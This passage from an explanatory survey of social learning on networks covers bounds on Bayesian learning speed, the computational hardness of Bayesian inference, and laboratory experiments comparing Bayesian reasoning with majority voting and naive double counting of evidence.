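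The proof compares a person with an observer who sees the same votes but none of the signals. After t rounds, the person's signals have total log-odds between −Lt and Lt. What the observer infers about those signals from the votes contributes log-odds in the same range, so the person's and the observer's overall log-odds differ by at most 2Lt. If people learned at a rate above 2L, the evidence from votes would grow faster than 2Lt, and eventually nobody's own signals could change their vote. But the votes would then reveal nothing new, so the evidence from them couldn't keep growing.

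With one-way links, some people can learn faster than the limit. If one person observes everyone and the others observe nobody, that person's learning speed grows in proportion to the size of the group. Huang and colleagues show that every network still contains somebody who learns no faster than 2L.

The bound on the slowest learner in *The Social Learning Barrier* holds whatever rules people follow, including rules of thumb. Voting correctly means voting with the others when they agree, but a vote informs others only if it depends on the voter's own signals. The bound is the best possible. On a large complete network, people can get close to it simply by following their own signals when these are decisive and otherwise following the most popular vote of the previous round. Huang and colleagues could not establish whether even two myopic Bayesians who watch each other learn faster than one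 alone.

These results don't give the missing rate for people who each have a single initial signal. Their total evidence is fixed, so they can approach certainty only if the group is large. When people receive new signals in every round, they approach certainty in a group of any size, and the limit is on how much the others speed this up.

### What a Bayesian has to work out

*Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016) raises a common objection to the Bayesian models, that repeated use of Bayes' rule on a network becomes very complex. Even a chain of three people requires some care. Tariq and Victor each observe only Uma, who observes both of them. Each person has one signal, the signals are equally accurate, and anyone whose evidence is balanced follows their own signal. Suppose Tariq's signal is 1.

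| Signals of Tariq, Uma and Victor | Uma's first vote | Uma's second vote | Tariq's third vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tariq learns Uma's signal from her first vote, and he votes 1 in the second round in all four cases. Uma's second vote is the majority of all three signals. If she switches from 0 to 1, Tariq can infer that Victor's signal is 1. If she stays at 0, he can infer that Victor's signal is 0, and he switches to 0 himself. If her first vote was 1, she repeats it whatever Victor's signal is, so Tariq learns nothing about Victor's signal. Uma must recognise that Tariq switches to 0 only in response to her vote, so his switch is not further evidence for 0.

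Tariq in effect keeps a list of possible signal combinations and crosses out those that don't fit what he has seen. On a longer chain, he would also have to work out what Uma would infer from Victor's votes in each case, which depends on what Victor would infer from his other neighbour, and so on. Each additional person doubles the list. On the square grid, a person's third vote depends on 13 signals, which allow 8,192 combinations. The eleventh vote depends on 221 signals, which allow about 3 × 10⁶⁶.

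In *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard*, Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2017) calculate that this method's running time grows roughly as 4ⁿ when signals are yes or no. The time grows faster than the list of combinations because, for each combination, a person must also work out what the other people's lists would look like.

### Proofs that no shortcut works everywhere

Even if one method is slow, another might be fast, so Hązła and colleagues study how hard it is to calculate a person's next vote from the network, the signal distributions, that person's signal and all the votes they have seen. The first two votes are easy to calculate, since the second only requires adding up log-odds, but the third is NP-hard. A fast method that always worked for the third vote would also provide fast solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer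 scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof starts from one of these problems, in which the task is to choose as few towns as possible on a map so that every road has a chosen town on at least one end. Hązła and colleagues build a network with one person for each town and one for each road. Only the town people have informative signals. Each road person observes the people for the two towns that the road connects, and votes 1 in the second round if at least one of them has the signal 1.

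Suppose an observer sees every road person vote 1. Every road must then touch a town with the signal 1. The number of towns with that signal is probably lower if a fairly small set of towns can touch every road than if only a very large set can. One further person's vote shifts the evidence so that this difference decides which state is more likely. The observer therefore can't vote correctly without solving the puzzle about the map. The observer should end up almost certain of one state or the other, so the difficulty doesn't come from near ties. The problem remains NP-hard if people announce probabilities instead of votes.

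A 2018 paper by the same four researchers proves that the problem is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder still. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes extremely long. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a game where two players take turns setting the variables of a logical formula. In the proof, one person's vote reflects the answer to a hard problem, which helps a later observer solve a harder one. Each additional turn in the game adds two rounds of voting. The result also holds on two-way networks, where the learning theorem applies.

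Úradník and colleagues showed that finding the best voting order is hard for a planner, but here the voters themselves must do the hard reasoning. Hązła and colleagues suggest that this difficulty may help explain why honest people keep disagreeing despite Aumann's theorem.

However, these are worst-case results. The networks are built for the proofs, and in the 2017 proof the difficult combinations of signals arise with exponentially small probability. A person who guessed only in those cases would lose almost no accuracy. Hązła and colleagues leave open whether the problem is hard for signals that are reasonably likely to occur.

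### Where the calculation is easy

The efficient algorithm for complete networks also works, with small changes, on any network where people observe everyone whom their neighbours observe. Each person can then keep a separate list of possible signals for every neighbour. With a hundred people and yes-or-no signals, these lists have at most 200 entries in total, instead of 2¹⁰⁰.

Reasoning is easier on trees than on other sparse networks because different branches don't share evidence. Once the state and Uma's own votes are fixed, what happens on one side of her is independent of what happens on the other, so she can analyse each side separately. *Efficient Bayesian Social Learning on Trees* uses this to reduce the computation needed by round t from exponential in (d − 1)ᵗ to exponential in td, where d is the largest number of neighbours. With five neighbours and six rounds, the exponent falls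 from 4,096 to 30, ignoring constants. A version of the method works for people who know only their own neighbours and the probability distribution from which the rest of the network was drawn. Huang and colleagues used the method to calculate the first ten rounds on a long chain where new signals keep arriving, and found that myopic people did worse than five people who shared their signals.

The calculation is also easy on every two-way network if people report numerical estimates and their errors are normally distributed. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning in Social Networks with Gaussian Estimators*, Mossel, Olsman and Tamuz (2010) suppose that each of N people measures an unknown number once, with equal precision, and then reports a best estimate in every round. Each estimate is a weighted average of the measurements. The weights depend on the network but not on the measurements, so people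 can compute them in advance with linear algebra.

If Tariq measures 3, Uma 6 and Victor 12, Uma reports 7 in the second round. Tariq knows this is the average of all three measurements, so he adopts it in the third round. When people reported votes instead of numbers, he sometimes learned nothing about Victor's signal. People report numbers in DeGroot averaging too, but here they remember earlier reports and account for the network's shape, so they don't count anyone's measurement twice.

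On any connected two-way network with diameter D, everyone reaches the average of all N measurements within 2N · D rounds. A person's estimate changes only when they learn a new combination of the measurements, which can happen at most N times. If anyone's estimate stays the same for 2D rounds, everyone has reached the average. Trees and some very symmetrical networks need only D rounds, the fewest possible. A chain of 10,000 people therefore takes 9,999 rounds, while the general limit is about 200 million.

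### Benchmarks and simple rules

Huang and colleagues defend rational agents as a benchmark for testing whether a group fails because its members are impatient or irrational. If perfect reasoners also lose 99 percent of the evidence, better reasoning would not prevent the loss. Hązła and colleagues, however, argue that a model is implausible if it requires people to do calculations that take prohibitively long.

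Simple rules sometimes lead to the same result. Majority voting does on infinite trees where everyone has at least five neighbours, and on good expanders where everyone has enough neighbours. In their proof about learning algorithms, Kearns and colleagues need only one property of Bayesian reasoning, uncorrelated errors, which ordinary regression also provides.

Simple rules can also waste good information. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2018) models people who combine one another's estimates, taking account of each person's confidence. With normally distributed errors, their consensus is right on average. But giving slightly better information to a central, poorly informed person can make the consensus less precise, because the group then relies more heavily on that person.

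## Experiments with people on small networks

Laboratory experiments can show which rule people use to turn what they see into a vote. In the usual design, the experimenters pick one of two urns at random, and each participant gets a private signal about which one it is, such as the colour of a ball drawn from it. Everyone guesses the urn, sees their neighbours' guesses and guesses again, without any new signals. Participants earn money for correct guesses.

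These groups are too small to test a theorem about growing networks directly. If seven people each have a signal that is right with probability 5/7, the majority of the signals is right only 89 percent of the time, so even a group that pooled its evidence perfectly would be wrong 11 percent of the time. But if an experiment identifies the rule people follow, the theorems can be used to work out what that rule would lead to in a large network, provided people still follow it there.

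### Three people

Choi, Gale and Kariv (2012) tested Gale and Kariv's Bayesian model on networks of three people. *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) describes the design. The experiment used a complete network, a star and a circle with one-way links, and the number of rounds was fixed in advance. Signals were right with probability 2/3. In one version everyone received a signal. In two others each person received one with a probability of 2/3 or 1/3, depending on the version, so a neighbour's first guess might not be based on any evidence.

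The working paper *A Theory and Experiments of Learning in Social Networks* reports that the Bayesian model accounts for behaviour in a variety of three-person networks. The model fits better when it assumes that people make random mistakes, make fewer of them when the consequences would be worse, and allow for the mistakes of others. In a later analysis by Choi, the most common type of participant reasoned much like a Bayesian.

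In a group of three, however, simple rules often lead to the same guess as Bayes' rule. For example, on the complete network, if everyone has a signal, both lead to the guess that most of the three signals support.

### Separating Bayesians from majority voters

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2022) chose seven-person networks on which the two kinds of reasoning lead to different guesses. They ran 95 sessions with 665 villagers in Karnataka, India, in 2011, and 50 sessions with 350 students at ITAM, a highly ranked university in Mexico City, in 2017. Each group played on three two-way networks. Each signal was right with probability 5/7. Everyone saw a drawing of the whole network and kept a record of their neighbours' earlier guesses. The game could end at random after each round and lasted about six rounds on average.

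The experimenters paid each person for one randomly chosen round. A correct guess earned a villager 100 rupees on top of 20 for taking part, together just under a day's wage. A student could earn 100 pesos on top of 50, slightly more than a research assistant's hourly pay.

The simple rule in this experiment is majority voting, in which people also count their own votes. In the second round, Bayesians and majority voters behave alike, but from the third round on they can differ.

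The differences are clearest in what Chandrasekhar and colleagues call a clan, a group of at least two people who each have at least as many neighbours inside the group as outside it. Once all the majority voters in a clan agree, none of them changes opinion again, as with two matching neighbours on a ring or a matching two-by-two block on the square grid.

Suppose seven people form a row of three triangles joined at the corners. Wanda belongs to the left and middle triangles, Yusuf to the middle and right ones, and Xavier only to the middle one. The state is 1, and four of the seven signals are correct.

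| | Other two on the left | Wanda | Xavier | Yusuf | Other two on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First votes | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Second votes, both rules | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| All later votes, majority voters | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Third votes, Bayesians | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Fourth votes, Bayesians | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |

If they are majority voters, Wanda, Xavier and the two people on the left form a clan that agrees on the wrong answer. If they are Bayesians, Wanda notices that Yusuf still votes 1 in the second round, although she and Xavier both voted 0. His other two neighbours must therefore have voted 1, or he would have been outnumbered. She now knows all seven signals and switches to 1. The two people on the left then copy her, because she sees everything they see.

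Chandrasekhar and colleagues looked for four kinds of behaviour that would never occur if everyone were a Bayesian and knew that the others were too:

| Behaviour, as a share of the cases where it could occur | Villagers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| A clan sticks to a wrong answer that Bayesians would have given up | 94.6% | 30.3% |
| Someone fails to copy a neighbour who sees everything they see | 82.9% | 54.5% |
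| Someone responds to later guesses that can't tell them anything new | 93.1% | 61.4% |
| Someone who could already infer the majority of the signals abandons it, as a majority voter would | 94.5% | 60.0% |

The first two tests are less conclusive than the others, because a Bayesian who suspects that a neighbour is a majority voter may have good reason not to copy that neighbour. The last two kinds of behaviour are mistakes for a Bayesian whatever the neighbours are like. Some of the figures are based on few cases, such as the 30.3 percent for students, which is based on only 33.

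### How many people reason like Bayesians

To estimate the share of Bayesians, Chandrasekhar and colleagues assumed that each person is either a Bayesian or a majority voter, and that Bayesians know how common each type is. They then found the share that made the observed guesses most probable. They also allowed for random mistakes, which they measured in the second round, where both types should guess alike. About 13 percent of the relevant guesses in each sample were mistakes.

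An estimated 10 percent of the villagers and 50 percent of the students are Bayesians, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. The data are compatible with no Bayesians at all among the villagers, and with a share of about 14 to 86 percent among the students. The difference between the samples has a standard error of about 23 points, so it is less certain than it appears from the four tests. The samples also differed in ways other than education, including country and year.

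The Bayesians in this model assume that others never make mistakes. By the fourth round, someone in 58 percent of the sessions had seen guesses that were impossible under the model. A second estimate, which uses only the first three rounds, gives 10 percent for the villagers and 40 percent for the students. Having the Bayesians allow for mistakes was impractical. Chandrasekhar and colleagues calculate that for seven people and six rounds, a computation that takes one second without mistakes would take about 377 million years with them, even if everyone were a Bayesian.

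### What people know about the network

A majority voter uses no information about the network beyond the neighbours' votes. Grimm and Mengel (2020), in *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks*, tested whether knowing more about the network makes a difference. Agranov and colleagues report that each group in this experiment had seven people on a star, a circle or a kite-shaped network, and that exactly four of the seven signals were correct. Some participants knew only their own neighbours, some also knew how many neighbours people in the network had, and others saw the whole network.

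This information changed the share of correct guesses, an effect that simple averaging or majority voting can't explain. The simple rule still matched more individual decisions than the Bayesian model did. When a group reached a consensus, each model predicted it correctly only 25 to 30 percent of the time.

Grimm and Mengel found that people partly discount neighbours whose information is correlated, though more crudely than a Bayesian would. In the rule they propose, people rely more on their own signal when more of their neighbours are linked to one another. Agranov and colleagues report that this rule also did better than both standard models on two other networks.

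### Groups of eighteen and forty

Agranov and colleagues' own experiment, reported in January 2026, used groups of eighteen. Over 41 sessions beginning in 2014, each of the 833 participants played ten games on one of seven two-way networks, including a complete network, a star and pairs of loosely linked cliques. Each signal was correct with probability 0.7. A game ended when nobody had changed their guess for three rounds, or at random after round 50. Participants earned $20 for a correct guess in one randomly chosen round and $5 for a wrong one.

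On the complete network, both standard models predict that everyone will adopt the majority signal in the second round. In the experiment, the whole group rarely did so, even by the end of a game. But most of the group ended up against the majority signal in only one of 38 games, so a final count would nearly always have given the same answer as Condorcet's count of the first votes.

The main problem was that people were reluctant to change their minds. About 92 percent of first guesses matched the person's signal. In the second round, people on the complete network whose first guess agreed with the majority kept that guess 98 percent of the time, but those in the minority switched only 62 percent of the time. On the other networks, the minority switched even less often.

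On a star, the outer people should copy the centre's second guess, because it reflects everyone's signals. When they disagreed with it, they copied it only 46 percent of the time. They had some reason to distrust it, because a person at the centre whose signal was in the minority followed the majority only 48 percent of the time. But Agranov and colleagues find that this was not enough to explain how rarely people copied.

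They tested the connection on a network with nine people in a clique and nine others linked only to one of its members, the gatekeeper. In a new set of games, everyone knew that the gatekeeper received no signal. Gatekeepers who would have been in the minority then made over 70 percent fewer errors, and the others copied them more often. The group did better with one fewer signal because the gatekeeper no longer had an opinion to defend.

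Majority voting doesn't describe this behaviour well either. Under majority voting, clique members with no outside links would adopt the clique's first majority opinion and keep it. They did so 96 percent of the time if they already agreed with it, but only 50 percent if they had to switch. Agranov and colleagues report that giving people's own opinions extra weight, or mixing Bayesians with majority voters, doesn't make the models fit.

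Groups of this size would sometimes fail even if every member were a perfect Bayesian. Suppose nine people form a clique, and each is also linked to one outsider. If six clique members have wrong signals and the other twelve people have right ones, each clique member sees at least six wrong votes out of ten. The whole clique settles on the wrong answer, and the outsiders copy it. A wrong consensus in such a group is therefore not evidence against the learning theorem, which concerns large networks and signals that rule out exact ties.

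In *Learning in Networks* (2023), Choi, Goyal and colleagues studied groups of forty people on a random network, a clustered network and a version of the royal family. Signals were again right with probability 0.7. Groups on the royal family network were more likely to keep a wrong consensus. According to Agranov and colleagues, the simple rule fitted much better than the Bayesian model, no group ended up unanimously right, and 25 to 30 percent of people never abandoned their signal.

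Brocas and Carrillo (2025) also found that wrong beliefs persisted in pockets, but their participants earned the reward only if everyone agreed, so the experiment tests coordination as well as learning.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who are reluctant to switch give other people's votes too little weight, but people can also give them too much by treating votes that rest on the same evidence as independent. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, looked for this second mistake in groups of forty people who each guessed once, one after another.

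The participants were 1,040 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person played ten games, always in the same position in the order of guessing. In half of the 260 games, people saw each earlier guess with probability 25 percent, and in the other half with probability 75 percent. They knew this probability but not who had seen whose guesses. The signals were normally distributed and varied in strength, and someone who relied on their signal alone would be right 69.15 percent of the time. People earned 25 cents for taking part and 25 cents for each correct guess, for an average total of $2.08.

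Among the last eight people in each group, accuracy exceeded 69.15 percent by 8.73 percentage points on the sparse networks and by 4.12 points on the dense ones. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.024) and confirmed a prediction that He and Dasaratha (*Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, 2017) had registered before collecting data.

They explain it by naive inference, which means treating every visible guess as if it reflected only the guesser's own signal. Suppose someone sees three guesses for state 1, but the second and third people merely copied the first. With these signals, one independent guess gives odds of about 2.2 to 1, and the two copies should not change that. A naive person counts the same evidence three times, multiplying the odds to about 11 to 1. On a dense network, the first few guesses influence nearly everything a later person sees, so they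 get counted many times, and the whole group may follow them even if they are wrong.

Dasaratha and He calculate that naive people in the last eight positions would be right about 88 percent of the time on sparse networks and 78 percent on dense ones. Bayesians would be right at least 96.8 percent of the time on dense networks, which leaves little room for sparse ones to do better. The participants were less accurate than either model predicts, at 78 percent on sparse networks and 73 percent on dense ones. They also went against their own signals only about 37 percent as often as the naive model predicts. The naive model correctly predicts that people do better on sparse networks, but it leaves out their reluctance to follow others.

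The advantage of sparse networks appeared only late in the order. People in positions 10 to 20 did slightly better on dense networks, and average accuracy over all forty positions didn't differ significantly between the two.

People might also do worse on dense networks because they find it hard to deal with so many guesses. To check this, Dasaratha and He ran a second experiment in 2020 with 624 people. The first 32 in each group saw nobody else's guesses, so their own were independent. Later participants who saw a quarter of these guesses on average were right 68.2 percent of the time, and those who saw three quarters were right 72.5 percent of the time. More guesses therefore helped when they were independent, which supports the double-counting explanation. But people made poor use of them, since by a rough calculation, someone who followed the majority of 23 such guesses would have been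 right almost 90 percent of the time.

Other experiments had similar results. Chandrasekhar and colleagues cite one by Luca Corazzini and others, in which groups of four exchanged numerical estimates and their final averages showed signs of double counting. Dasaratha and He describe an experiment by Erik Eyster, Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker in which many people responded correctly when everyone could see all earlier guesses. On a more complicated network, the naive model matched more of the guesses than the Bayesian model did.

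### Advice before a majority vote

In *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, Buechel and Mechtenberg (2016) studied groups that decide by majority vote after some members have received advice. Only experts have signals. An expert may send a recommendation to an audience of uninformed voters, and anyone may abstain.

For example, suppose there are five experts with competence 0.6 and four uninformed voters who all listen to the same expert. If the four abstain, the majority is right with probability 0.683. If they follow their expert, that expert controls five of the nine votes, and the probability falls to 0.6.

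A follower who thinks strategically would see that if the other three followers follow the expert, her own vote matters only when the remaining four experts all oppose the recommendation. In that case, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 that the recommendation is wrong.

In the laboratory, uninformed voters abstained more often when their expert had too large an audience, but not often enough. The vote lost more accuracy when the experts' audiences were more unequal in size. Experts were also more reluctant to give advice when they had a very large audience and didn't feel well informed.

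### Applying the results to large networks

Chandrasekhar and colleagues prove that, with their mixture of types, some people can stay wrong forever however large the network grows. If a fixed share of people are majority voters, and the share who belong to clans of some fixed size doesn't shrink to zero as the network grows, then the share who stay wrong forever doesn't shrink to zero either. This holds even if the Bayesians plan ahead.

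For example, suppose people are in clans of three and each person's signal is right with probability 5/7. If half the population are majority voters, the chance that all three members of a clan are majority voters with wrong signals is (½ × 2/7)³, or about 0.3 percent. If nine in ten are majority voters, the chance is 1.7 percent. These figures don't depend on the size of the population. They are lower limits on the chance that a clan agrees on a wrong answer, because it can also do so later.

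Clans seem to be common in real networks. Chandrasekhar and colleagues simulated majority voting with p = 0.6 on the information-sharing networks of 75 Indian villages. On average, 20 to 25 percent of households stayed wrong, and in the worst case more than 45 percent did.

These figures assume that people in a village treat their neighbours' opinions as participants treated anonymous guesses. In a real conversation, people can also give reasons and say where they heard something. The rule may also change with the size of the network. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, people in the minority were more willing to switch when they had more neighbours and when fewer of those neighbours agreed with them.
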